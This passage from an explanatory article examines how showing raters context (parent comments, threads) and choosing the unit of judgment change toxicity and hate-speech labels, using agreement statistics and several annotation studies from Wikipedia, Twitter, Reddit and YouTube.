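# How the unit of judgment affects harm labels: sentences, messages and whole conversations

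## What raters see, what they label and what a classifier reads

Harm labeling is the marking of text as toxic, hateful, harassing or otherwise harmful. Online platforms and AI companies use the labels to train and test classifiers, which are programs that sort new text into harmful and harmless. The labels come from human raters, often paid crowd workers, and lately also from language models. How much text a rater gets to read can change the label. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reply that reads "Keep the hell out". A moderator who sees only those four words will probably take them as abuse, but they answer the question "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?"

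An earlier message can also make a reply look rude. "Nope, I don't think so" hardly looks rude on its own, but it does as an answer to "might it be that I am sincere?", an example from *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020). In both examples, the message being labeled is the target, and the message it replies to is the parent. Context is any text that a rater sees with the target but does not label, usually the earlier messages. A label on the target is out-of-context if the raters saw only the target, and in-context if they also saw context.

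### Three choices behind every label

Anyone who builds a harm dataset decides what text raters see and what text their labels apply to. Whoever trains a classifier on the dataset then decides what text the classifier reads. These decisions are easy to confuse because all three texts are the same for a lone comment, but they can differ for anything larger. In the table, a turn is one speaker's message in a dialogue.

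| Arrangement | Text the rater sees | Text the label describes | Text the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone comment | The comment | The comment | The comment |
| Comment with its parent | The comment and its parent | The comment | The comment, with or without its parent |
| Question-answer pair | The question and the answer | The pair as one item | The question and the answer |
| Whole conversation | Every turn | The exchange as one item | Every turn |

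The piece of text that the label describes is the unit of judgment. A rater looking at a comment with its parent and a rater looking at a question with its answer both have two messages on the screen, but they are judging different things. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make methamphetamine, and the chatbot declines and suggests help for addiction. A rater labeling the question would call it harmful, and a rater labeling the answer, with the question as context, would call it harmless. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, a large set of labeled question-answer pairs, had raters judge the pair as a whole. Their raters marked a pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and a good answer could neutralize the risk in a bad question. By that standard the exchange is safe. (Ji and colleagues' own methamphetamine example has a chatbot that supplies the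 recipe, which makes the pair extremely harmful.)

Raters can read a longer exchange in full and give it one conversation-level label, or a researcher can compute a label from those on the separate messages. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) computes it, counting a stretch of a discussion thread as positive for a category if at least one comment in it is. Under that rule, the methamphetamine exchange is harmful because of the question. The same two messages can therefore be labelled harmful or safe depending on the unit and the rule, without any rater making a mistake. Comparing these labels as if they described the same thing is misleading. *CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to check AI systems against changeable safety policies, lists differing units of annotation among the main causes of mismatched safety labels across benchmarks.

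Many recent datasets show raters the surrounding conversation but have them label a single message. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, showed raters a Reddit post and a chain of replies with one comment highlighted, and asked about that comment. For *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), raters judged single Instagram messages after seeing the ten before each one. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), on people's chats with AI companions, also labels single turns, but some of its labels depend heavily on the rest of the dialogue. Coders labeled a user's report of distress as a relational harm only if the surrounding dialogue tied the distress to the AI relationship, not if the user was just telling the AI about trouble that began elsewhere. A classifier that reads only the turn lacks the evidence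 the coders used.

A conversation-level label does not identify which turn led to it. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) uses a corpus of 60,000 dialogues, each with a harm category and a separate label for whether it is harmful. The text prepared for its classifier has a marker of the speaker's role before every turn.

A classifier's input can differ from what the raters saw. Pavlopoulos and colleagues varied the two independently. They collected out-of-context labels on 10,000 Wikipedia comments and in-context labels on 10,000 others, and on each set they trained some classifiers that read only the target comment and some that also read its parent. They then tested all the classifiers against in-context labels, assuming that raters who see more context are more reliable. The simplest way to give a classifier the parent is to join the two messages into one string. Other methods turn each message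 into its own list of numbers and merge the lists before the final decision. Xenos and colleagues used the simplest method with Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective had been trained on labels from raters who never saw a parent comment, so in that test its input included context those raters had lacked.

### From several ratings to one label

Raters disagree, so most datasets collect several ratings per item and then merge them. The merged label can be either the majority's answer, commonly called a hard label, or the distribution of all the answers, called a soft label (*Crowd-Calibrator*, 2024). Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, give an example in which two raters call a post hate speech and a third calls it offensive. The hard label is hate speech, and the soft label is 0.67 hate speech and 0.33 offensive. In the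 training part of the dataset they studied, raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts, so a majority vote discards at least one rater's answer for about half the posts.

Datasets differ in how they handle disagreement between raters. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Of these, 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in extra raters, eight settled disagreements in meetings, and nine discarded the items on which raters disagreed. A few set some other threshold for calling an item positive. Some datasets keep the votes themselves. For example, *DICES Dataset* (2023) records ratings of chatbot conversations as distributions, broken down by the raters' demographic groups.

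The rule for merging ratings affects how large the influence of context appears to be. Suppose two of five raters call a message harmful when they see it alone, and three of five do when they see its parent. That difference of one vote flips the majority label. If the count instead rises from three to five, the share of raters who see harm climbs from 60% to 100%, but the majority label stays the same. A study that counts label flips can therefore reach quite different conclusions from one that compares shares, even with the same ratings. Pavlopoulos and colleagues averaged their ratings and rounded to a yes or no, while Xenos and colleagues kept the share. Discarding disputed items is the worst rule for measuring the influence of context. Wang and colleagues warn that it risks losing the difficult and ambiguous cases, and a reply that makes sense only next to its parent is likely to be one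 of them.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read but it flatters the raters, since two people choosing labels at random would agree on some items anyway. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that raters could reach, and the numerator is how much they did reach. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed only as often as expected by chance.

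Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both raters call the same 20 utterances statements and the same 50 requests, so observed agreement is 0.70. One rater uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, their expected agreement would have been 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, much lower than the observed agreement.

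Several scores are called kappa, and they differ in how they estimate chance agreement, so kappas from different studies are comparable only if the studies estimated it in the same way. Cohen's kappa, used in the calculation above, uses each rater's own rates. Fleiss's kappa pools all raters' rates and handles more than two raters by counting agreeing pairs, so a two-to-one split among three raters counts as one agreeing pair out of three. Free-marginal kappa assumes that every label is equally likely. Xenos and colleagues report 92% agreement and a free-marginal kappa of 83.93%, which fits the formula for two equally likely labels, where chance agreement is one half. Since most of their posts were harmless, a kappa based on the raters' actual rates would have been lower for the same ratings.

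Raw agreement on harm labels is often much higher than agreement corrected for chance. In a small check for *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two raters looking for personal attacks agreed on 96 of 100 comments, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.69. Based on the kappa formula, the raters would have agreed on about 87 comments by chance alone, because prevalence (the share of items labeled harmful) was low.

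Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but counts disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were pooled and paired at random. For the 100 utterances, $D_o$ is 0.30 and $D_e$ is about 0.457, so alpha is about 0.34, close to kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also weight disagreements by their size, so that "harmless" against "very toxic" counts more than "toxic" against "very toxic".

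The threshold for a good agreement score is a matter of convention. Computational linguists have often treated 0.67 as the minimum for acceptable reliability, while Schouten and colleagues follow an older scale on which values from 0.2 to 0.6 are fair to moderate. A high score cannot prove that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Raters may also all lack the same context. Five raters who see only "Keep the hell out" may all label it abuse, even though the surrounding conversation could show that it isn't.

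### Scoring a classifier against the labels

Precision is the share of the items a classifier flags that really carry the harmful label. Recall is the share of the harmful items that the classifier flags. Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 50 have a harmful label. A classifier flags 60 messages, and 30 of those are among the 50. Its precision is 30/60, or 0.50, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

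$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example, F1 is about 0.55. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is 95%, but a classifier that flagged nothing would also score 95%. Researchers therefore seldom rely on accuracy when harm is rare. Some report ROC AUC instead, which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly drawn harmful item a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one, and is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses.

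All of these measures treat the labels as correct. If the test labels come from raters who saw only the target, a classifier that reads the parent and rightly lets "Keep the hell out" pass has lower recall as a result. A classifier's measured performance therefore depends partly on what the raters saw.

### Why early datasets labeled comments alone

In 2020 Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed the ten public datasets of toxic language they knew of. Raters had labeled comments without any context in seven of them, including the two largest English sets, which had 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform and 223,549 from Wikipedia.

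The three exceptions were also missing some context. Raters of Gao and Huang's 1,528 comments on Fox News articles considered the article's title and the earlier comments, but the published data did not contain enough information to rebuild the threads. Raters of 31,633 comments from Aljazeera's site saw the article's title but not the parent comment. A Greek set of 1.6 million comments recorded the decisions of professional moderators who followed entire threads, but the released data did not include those threads. So even the two datasets whose labels took the conversation into account could not be used to train a classifier to read a target comment together with its parent.

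According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, most of this work implicitly assumed that comments can be judged independently. One practical reason was probably that early projects aimed for scale. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gathered more than 100,000 human-labeled Wikipedia comments and trained a classifier that labeled another 63 million. The way researchers found their material probably also mattered. Wang and colleagues count 73 datasets out of 135 whose makers searched for keywords or hashtags, and a keyword search returns single posts without the conversations around them.

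Including context on crowdsourcing platforms is also expensive and slow, according to Xenos and colleagues, because it is hard to make sure that raters have considered it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the preceding comments, the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The team went back to showing only the parent comment and the discussion title, and added a question about whether the parent was more, less or equally toxic compared with the comment being rated. Workers could not answer it without reading the parent. Both groups were describing their own studies, but earlier teams probably had the same problem.

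Schouten and colleagues write that many existing datasets still contain posts with no context, and they had to compromise on context in their own. Asking raters to read dozens of comments was impractical, so they cut each Reddit discussion into chains of replies, preferring chains of about five comments. Their raters therefore saw only a selection from the conversation.

The assumption that comments can be judged without context also went largely unexamined. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues began their study, nobody had published even basic statistics on how often context changes the perceived toxicity of a post.

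## Experiments that label the same messages with and without context

Pavlopoulos and colleagues set out to supply those statistics, and at least five other teams followed. Raters label the same messages both alone and with context, and the researchers count how many majority labels flip. In the studies whose published figures allow a count, the label flipped for 5% to 38% of messages. The teams disagree about whether context makes messages look more harmful or less. Some flips have nothing to do with context, because two groups of raters would disagree on some messages even if both saw the same text.

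### Flips in both directions

Pavlopoulos and colleagues randomly selected 250 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw only the target comment. A separate group also saw the discussion's title and the parent comment, which the target replied to. Three workers from each group judged each comment. The group without context labeled 11 comments toxic, and the group with context labeled 16.

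The net rise of five came from 13 changed labels. Nine comments were labeled toxic only when raters saw the context, and four were labeled toxic only when they did not. One of the four asked about "flaming gays", which looks like abuse without the parent comment, but the editors were discussing a flame on a gay pride emblem. Only seven comments were labeled toxic in both conditions.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues report the rise as statistically significant, but the flips are only weak evidence that context shifts labels in one direction. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, 13 flips would split at least as unevenly as nine to four about 27% of the time. Their larger collection of Wikipedia comments is stronger evidence of a rise. Raters found 59 toxic comments among the 10,000 they saw without context and 151 among the 10,000 they saw with it. The two sets contained different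 comments, so it is impossible to count flips between them.

On Twitter, the change was larger and went in the opposite direction. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) took 8,018 tweets from an existing set of about 100,000 labeled tweets, keeping those that were still online and had at least one earlier tweet in their thread. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, labeled each tweet after reading the earlier ones. About three months later, workers from the same pool labeled the tweets alone. By majority vote of three ratings per tweet, 1,472 tweets (18%) were labeled abusive when shown alone and 800 (10%) when shown in context.

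Here too, labels flipped in both directions, which the totals don't show. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul et al., 2021) compared the two sets of labels tweet by tweet and found 1,070 flips, 81% of them from abusive to harmless when raters saw the context. Together with the totals, this means that 871 tweets changed from abusive to harmless and 199 from harmless to abusive. A quarter of the tweets that raters labeled abusive in context were labeled harmless without it.

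Much of what the raters forgave was swearing. In one of Menini and colleagues' examples, a tweet reads "I'm fucking hanging up now", which sounds aggressive until the reader sees that it answers a friend's joke about making a rude phone call. To measure the pattern, they checked every tweet against a list of profanities and calculated the phi coefficient, which measures how closely two yes-or-no properties go together:

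$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of tweets that are both profane and abusive, $n_{00}$ the number that are neither, $n_{10}$ the number that are only profane and $n_{01}$ the number that are only abusive. Phi is 0 if the two properties are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. It was 0.77 for tweets labeled alone and 0.39 for the same tweets in context. Phi cannot reach 1 when abusive tweets are rarer than profane ones, but this explains only part of the drop. A phi of 0.77 is possible only if at most about 28% of the tweets were profane, and even at that share, phi could have been as high as 0.54 with 800 abusive labels. Raters who saw a tweet alone apparently relied on swear words much more than raters who saw the thread.

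### Hate and counter-speech on Reddit

A reply can also use hateful-sounding words to attack hate speech, which a yes-or-no label cannot show. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, therefore used three labels: hate, counter-hate (which challenges or condemns hate in another comment) and neutral. They gathered 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each a parent comment and a reply, in which at least one of the two contained a word from a list of hate words. In one phase, 375 workers read the parent and then labeled the reply, while in the other, 299 different workers labeled the reply without seeing the parent.

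Workers who saw the reply "You're a sick person" on its own labeled it hate. It was responding to a message that told someone to go and watch incest porn, and workers who saw that message too labeled the reply counter-hate. The label for another reply, "A brick is more effective", changed from neutral to hate when workers could see that the message before it recommended hitting a woman in the face with a chair.

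Yu and colleagues write that judgments change for most comments when raters see the parent. Their own figures imply about 38%. In context, 28% of the replies were hate, 23% counter-hate and 49% neutral. The paper's table of changes takes each of these groups and lists the labels that the same replies received alone:

| Label in context | Hate alone | Counter-hate alone | Neutral alone |
|---|---|---|---|
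| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

The share of replies that kept their label is 0.28 × 0.574 + 0.23 × 0.262 + 0.49 × 0.822, or about 62%.

This calculation is right only if the rows are the in-context labels. The table marks them that way, and each row adds up to 100%. So 34.2% of the replies labeled hate in context had been labeled neutral alone. The paper's text reverses this and reports that 34.2% of hate comments become neutral when raters see the parent. That cannot be right, because if the rows were the labels given alone, about four-fifths of the replies would have had to start as counter-hate for 23% to end as counter-hate. At most 26% of all replies could then have ended as hate, but 28% did.

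Multiplying the rows by their shares also shows that replies labeled alone were 25% hate, 12% counter-hate and 63% neutral. Context therefore raised the share of hate by only three points, but about 12% of all replies gained the hate label and 9% lost it. The share of counter-hate changed the most, nearly doubling, which makes sense because raters can hardly recognize an objection without seeing what it objects to.

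### Scores that move while the majority stays

Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 comments at random from the Civil Comments set, whose original raters had seen each comment alone. They had five new raters judge each one alongside the comment it replied to, then compared the share of raters in each group who called it toxic. That share was lower with context for 24.3% of the comments, higher for 9.6% and unchanged for the rest.

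One of the comments accused another user of bigotry and asked whether all Chinese people looked alike to them. 70% of raters called it toxic when they saw it alone, but none did when they also saw the parent comment, which complained about immigrants who "destroyed the environment in their country". For another comment, "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", the share rose from 36.6% to 80% when raters saw that it answered a jibe at someone called Don.

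Changes of that size are rare. When Xenos and colleagues turned the scores into yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of the labels were the same with and without context. Context changed a third of the scores, but only about one in six of those changes crossed the line between harmless and toxic. It would therefore have affected few decisions on a platform that removes comments by majority vote, but would have changed the training data for a third of the comments if the scores were used to train a classifier.

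### When raters judge the context too

Adding context can also change the unit of judgment without anyone intending it. Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, collected 21,000 ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. All were direct responses to a post, so the context was the post's title and image. The share of toxic votes rose from 33.5% without context to 37.9% with it, and the share of comments with a toxic majority rose from 28.1% to 31.1%. (The paper calls the difference significant but prints "p > 0.05" next to it, probably a slip.)

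However, the two groups answered different questions. Raters without context judged only the comment, while raters with context judged whether the whole sample, including the title and image, was toxic. Raters with context then marked which part made it toxic. They marked only the context in 15.7% of the toxic samples, and the comment, alone or together with the context, in 81.2%.

If we count only the ratings in which raters blamed the comment, the toxic share in context is about 31% (0.812 × 37.9%), lower than the 33.5% for comments shown alone. The reported rise therefore seems to come from raters judging the titles and images toxic, and the comments may have looked slightly milder in context. Madhyastha and colleagues correctly point out that, without the additional information, their study would have counted cases where only the context was toxic as neutral. But those cases should be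 counted as neutral anyway if the label is meant to describe the comment.

### Two misreported results

Raters in the earlier Wikipedia study found more toxic comments when they saw the parent comment, 16 against 11 in the small set and 151 against 59 in the large one. Xenos and colleagues report that those raters found fewer, and describe the study as consistent with their own finding of fewer toxic comments in context. They make this mistake even though Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos worked on both studies. It also appears in an earlier workshop paper on the same 10,000 comments, *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021).

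Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, make the opposite mistake. They cite the workshop paper as evidence that raters give more toxic labels in context, although it reports lower scores for 2,408 comments and higher scores for 960. On that basis they treat the direction of the effect as "mostly answered by now". Readers would conclude from their paper that the studies agree on a rise, and from Xenos and colleagues that they agree on a fall. Menini and colleagues (2021) correctly noted, with surprise, that their result was the opposite of the Wikipedia one.

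### How much of the change is noise

Raters are inconsistent, so a second round of labeling changes some labels even if the text stays the same. The best way to measure this would be to run the same condition twice with the same instructions, but the Twitter data offer a rough substitute. The original raters also saw the 8,018 tweets without context, and they labeled 1,931 hateful or abusive. Menini and colleagues' raters labeled 1,472 that way without context, a drop of 459, compared with the drop of 672 when context was added. Much of the 459 may be due to different instructions, since the makers of the original set used four categories and adjusted their definitions as they went along. Menini and colleagues relabeled the tweets without context for this reason, so that both of their own rounds followed the same guidelines.

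Anuchitanukul and colleagues read the 1,070 flips to try to determine their causes. They attributed 55% to context and 31% to rater error, and called the remaining 14% arbitrary. By that count, context changed the labels of about 590 tweets, or 7.3% of the set, compared with 13.3% for all flips. The paper gives the share of all flips as 12%, which does not match its own count. A single author did the coding, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have assigned the same causes. Someone who has read the thread can also easily think of a reason for a flip, which may have inflated the share attributed to context.

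The directions of the flips provide a separate check on how many were caused by context. If context had no effect, and the raters and instructions were otherwise alike, chance would flip about as many tweets from abusive to harmless as from harmless to abusive. Instead, 871 flipped to harmless and 199 flipped to abusive. The surplus of 672, or 63% of all flips, must have a systematic cause. This is most likely the context, since Menini and colleagues used the same worker pool and guidelines in both rounds. The audit measures something slightly different, because context can also make a tweet look worse, but the two estimates are close enough to suggest that context caused somewhat more than half of the flips on Twitter.

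Xenos and colleagues' scores are harder to interpret, because the number of raters also differed between the conditions. They report ten original raters per comment and five in context. Imagine that each rater has a 10% chance of calling a certain comment toxic, whether or not the parent is visible, so that context has no effect at all. Let $X$ be the number of toxic votes from ten raters and $Y$ the number from five. The two scores are equal only if $X = 2Y$:

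$$P(X = 2Y) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} P(X=2k)\,P(Y=k) \approx 0.206 + 0.064 + 0.001 \approx 0.27$$

The first term is the chance that nobody in either group votes toxic. The second is the chance of two toxic votes out of ten and one out of five, and the third is the chance of four out of ten and two out of five. The remaining terms are negligible. So the scores differ 73% of the time even if context has no effect. The score from ten raters is higher 41% of the time and lower 32% of the time, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one person who sees toxicity (65% for ten raters, 41% for five). A study that compared ten raters without context to five raters with it would therefore seem to show that context lowers the score more often than it raises it.

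Real comments vary, and most in the sample drew no toxic votes in either condition, so noise would change far fewer than 73% of their scores. Even so, a change in a third of the scores is poor evidence that context matters. The imbalance between falls and rises is better evidence, but its strength depends on the actual number of raters.

That number was probably smaller than ten for most comments. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, rebuilt the discussion threads of 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments and found that 66% of the comments had exactly four raters, while some had many more. Xenos and colleagues also give an example with a score of 36.6%, which ten raters cannot produce. With four raters instead of ten in the calculation, the scores still differ 61% of the time, but the built-in tilt almost disappears, with the group without context giving the higher score 32%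 of the time and the lower score 29% of the time. The number of raters therefore probably doesn't explain the real imbalance of 24.3% to 9.6%, at least for the comments with four raters. Differences between the two groups of raters could still explain some of it, because Xenos and colleagues took the labels without context from an older project.

Having four raters in one condition and five in the other also affects yes-or-no labels. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic. By that rule, the four original raters found 7.2% of the replies in Xenos and colleagues' set toxic, and the five who saw the parent found 1.2%. Part of this drop is probably due to ties, because a two-two split among four raters counts as toxic, while five raters need three toxic votes. If each vote had a 10% chance of being toxic, four raters would reach the threshold 5.2%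 of the time and five raters 0.9% of the time. This example exaggerates the effect because real comments are not all alike.

The treatment of ties would also explain why the two papers' figures are inconsistent. A drop from 7.2% to 1.2% requires at least 6% of the labels to change, but Xenos and colleagues report that only 5.3% did. They probably counted ties as harmless.

### Why the direction differs

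The next table compares the results. Each percentage is a share of all the messages in the study. For Yu and colleagues, "harmful" means hate. The figures for Xenos and colleagues' data follow Yue and Vance's rule.

| Study | Messages | Context | Harmful alone | Harmful in context | Became harmful | Stopped being harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments, random | Parent and discussion title | 4.4% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
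| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | Earlier tweets in the thread | 18.4% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 10.9% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 9,903 news comments, random | Parent | 7.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% at most | 6.0% at least |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments, found by hate words | Parent | 25% | 28% | 12% | 9% |
| Madhyastha and colleagues | 1,500 Reddit comments removed by moderators | Post title and image | 28.1% | 31.1% | not reported | not reported |

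The Wikipedia and Twitter results disagree partly because harmful messages were rarer in the Wikipedia data, and only a message labeled harmful can lose that label. On Wikipedia, context could have removed the toxic label from only 11 comments and added it to 239. On Twitter, it could have removed the abusive label from 1,472 tweets.

The two studies look more alike when the changes are measured as shares of the labels given without context. Context changed the label from harmless to toxic for 3.8% of the harmless Wikipedia comments, and from harmless to abusive for 3.0% of the harmless tweets. It changed the label to harmless for 4 of the 11 toxic comments (36%) and 871 of the 1,472 abusive tweets (59%). At the Wikipedia rates, about 535 tweets would have stopped being labeled abusive and about 246 would have become abusive, so the number of abusive tweets would still have fallen. The rate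 of 4 in 11 is very uncertain, but the calculation shows that context could work in much the same way on both platforms and still raise the number of harmful labels on one and lower it on the other.

Prevalence cannot explain the Reddit results, because a quarter or more of the comments were labelled harmful when shown alone and the totals still rose with context. In Madhyastha and colleagues' study, the total probably rose because raters with context judged the title and image as well. In Yu and colleagues' study, it probably rose because of how they found their comments. They searched for hate words in parent comments as well as replies, so they collected many replies to hateful comments, and a harmless-looking reply to a hateful comment may well endorse it. About 16% of the replies labelled not hateful alone were labelled hateful with context, four to five times the rate for the Wikipedia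 comments and the tweets. Keyword sampling cannot explain all the differences between studies, though, because the totals in the two random samples, from Wikipedia and from news sites, moved in opposite directions.

The amount of context does not explain the reversal either. Menini and colleagues suggest that it might, since Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed their Wikipedia raters only the parent comment and the title. But 3,493 of Menini and colleagues' tweets had just one earlier tweet, so the raters of those tweets saw about as much context as the Wikipedia raters did. The share of those tweets labeled abusive still fell with context, from 20.0% to 11.6%. Scores also fell in Xenos and colleagues' study, where raters saw only the parent comment.

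More context may still strengthen the effect. Menini and colleagues found that raters called 12% of the tweets abusive when they had one earlier tweet to read, 10% with two to five and 6% with more than five. Part of this decline isn't due to reading the thread, because tweets from longer threads were also called abusive less often when raters saw them alone (14% for those with more than five earlier tweets). The effect of context still grows after accounting for this difference, but more slowly than the raw shares would indicate. Compared with the shares when raters saw the tweets alone, context reduced abusive labels by 42% with one earlier tweet, 47% with two to five and 56% with more than five.

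How people talk on each platform probably matters too. Friends on Twitter swear at each other in fun, and raters can tell they are joking from the thread. On Wikipedia's talk pages, a polite phrase can turn out to be hostile sarcasm when read with the insult it answers. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of "Great argument!", written in reply to someone who had called another editor stupid. The evidence for this explanation is mostly examples, though. The studies differ in platform, definition of harm and raters, so comparing their results can't show how much of the difference is due to the platform.

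The tone of the parent comment may also matter. In Xenos and colleagues' data, Yue and Vance found that replies to toxic parents were 2.48 times as likely to be labeled toxic as replies to other parents when raters saw only the reply, and 3.36 times as likely when they also saw the parent. Raters may be less willing to excuse a rough reply in a hostile exchange. But Yue and Vance also found, in the full corpus, that this ratio rises whenever a comment needs a larger share of toxic votes to count as toxic. Going from two votes out of four to three out of five raises the required share, so the increase may not come from context.

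Whether context makes comments look more or less toxic can also depend on the raters. Madhyastha and colleagues had left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning workers label the same 500 Reddit comments with and without context, using different workers for each condition. With context, the share of comments that a majority called toxic rose from 27.4% to 34.8% in the left-leaning group and from 23.4% to 31.0% in the centrist group, but fell from 10.2% to 4.8% in the right-leaning group. Only three raters per group labeled each comment in each condition, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. Still, a study that recruited mostly right-leaning workers could have reported that context makes Reddit comments look less toxic.

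The instructions in the Wikipedia study may also have raised some toxicity ratings. Only the workers who saw the parent comment had to answer the extra question about its toxicity, so they thought about toxicity once more than the other group did. Ljubešić and colleagues avoided differences between groups of raters by using the same ten trained raters in both conditions, and they too found more hate speech in YouTube comments when raters saw the context.

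## Whether context makes raters agree more

When context changes a label, many researchers use agreement between raters to decide which version to trust, on the theory that raters disagree more when they have to guess what a message means. Ljubešić and colleagues tested this by having the same ten raters label the same comments with and without context. The raters agreed slightly more when they saw context, but the evidence for this gain is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

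### Ten raters and 10,759 YouTube comments

The comments came from 100 discussion threads under videos about COVID-19. The raters, all master's students in Ljubljana, had each labeled about 20,000 English comments in earlier projects. They sorted the comments into four classes: acceptable, inappropriate (vulgar), offensive, and violent (inciting physical violence). In the first round they worked through whole threads. Two weeks later they labeled the same comments in isolation and in random order. Four different people labeled each comment, two in each round.

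For each rater, Ljubešić and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha with the other nine, giving more weight to disagreements between classes further apart in severity. Alpha was higher in context for eight of the ten raters, and about 0.035 higher on average. They tested this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of those that go against the trend. The two exceptions had ranks 1 and 3, which add up to 4. If each difference were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, 14 of the 1,024 possible patterns would be at least this lopsided, which gives p = 0.014.

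Eight of ten raters agreed more in context on replies (p = 0.014), and seven did on top-level comments (p = 0.084). A clearer gain on replies would fit the fact that they depend more on what came before them, but the team did not test whether one gain was larger than the other, and the counts differ by only one rater. Replies were also generally harder to agree on. In 15 of 20 comparisons, a rater's alpha was lower on replies than on top-level comments, even though replies were longer on average and so gave raters more text to judge from.

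Raters used the "acceptable" label 2.5 percentage points more often when they saw comments alone. The largest relative change was in the rare "violent" class. To count the changes, Ljubešić and colleagues paired each label a comment received in context with each label it received alone, giving four pairings per comment. In 62 pairings, the comment was labeled violent in context and acceptable alone, and in 23 it was the reverse. Only 52 pairings had the "violent" label both in context and alone.

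These counts are of pairings between a rater who had context and one who did not, so a single comment can count up to four times. "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" accounts for four of the 62, because both raters with context called it violent and both raters without context called it acceptable. It appeared under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress, so the raters with context knew which room it meant. The 62 pairings could come from as few as 16 comments, which makes the ratio of 62 to 23 less certain than it looks. Most of these extreme cases depended on the topic of the video and the tone of the whole thread. Raters who saw only the parent comment, as in the Civil Comments study, would have missed much of that.

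### Ten scores that overlap

The Wilcoxon test treats the ten differences as independent pieces of evidence, and they are not. Every comment has two raters in each round, so every disagreement lowers two people's scores. Ten raters form 45 pairs, and each pair's shared comments count towards both members. Suppose that the only noise is random variation in how well each pair agrees, and that it is equally large for all pairs. Any two raters then have one of their nine pairs in common, so their scores have a correlation of $\rho = 1/9$. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is

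$$\frac{\sigma^2}{10}\,(1 + 9\rho) = \frac{\sigma^2}{10} \times 2$$

This is twice what it would be for independent scores, so the ten raters provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. Allowing for the overlap raises the p-value from 0.014 to about 0.09, by a rough normal approximation.

The real overlap between the scores is probably worse, because a rater who became careless in the second round would lower the second-round scores of all nine colleagues. Threads also link the scores. If both raters of a comment read its whole thread, each pair shared only about two threads in the first round, and one unusually clear or confusing thread could shift their result. Resampling whole threads would have estimated the uncertainty more reliably.

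Ljubešić and colleagues put the round with context first so that any benefit from practice would work against their hypothesis, but boredom in the second round would have worked in its favor. The experiment is still the best evidence that context raises agreement on harm labels, but there is a fair chance that the true gain is close to zero.

### The same agreement at different prevalence

Another problem with nearly every comparison of agreement scores is that kappa and alpha depend on how common the harmful label is, as well as on how often raters agree. Suppose two raters label two sets of 100 messages and disagree on six messages in each set. If each rater calls five messages harmful in the first set and 30 in the second, kappa is about 0.37 for the first and 0.86 for the second.

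| | 5% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 2 | 27 |
| Only one rater says harmful | 6 | 6 |
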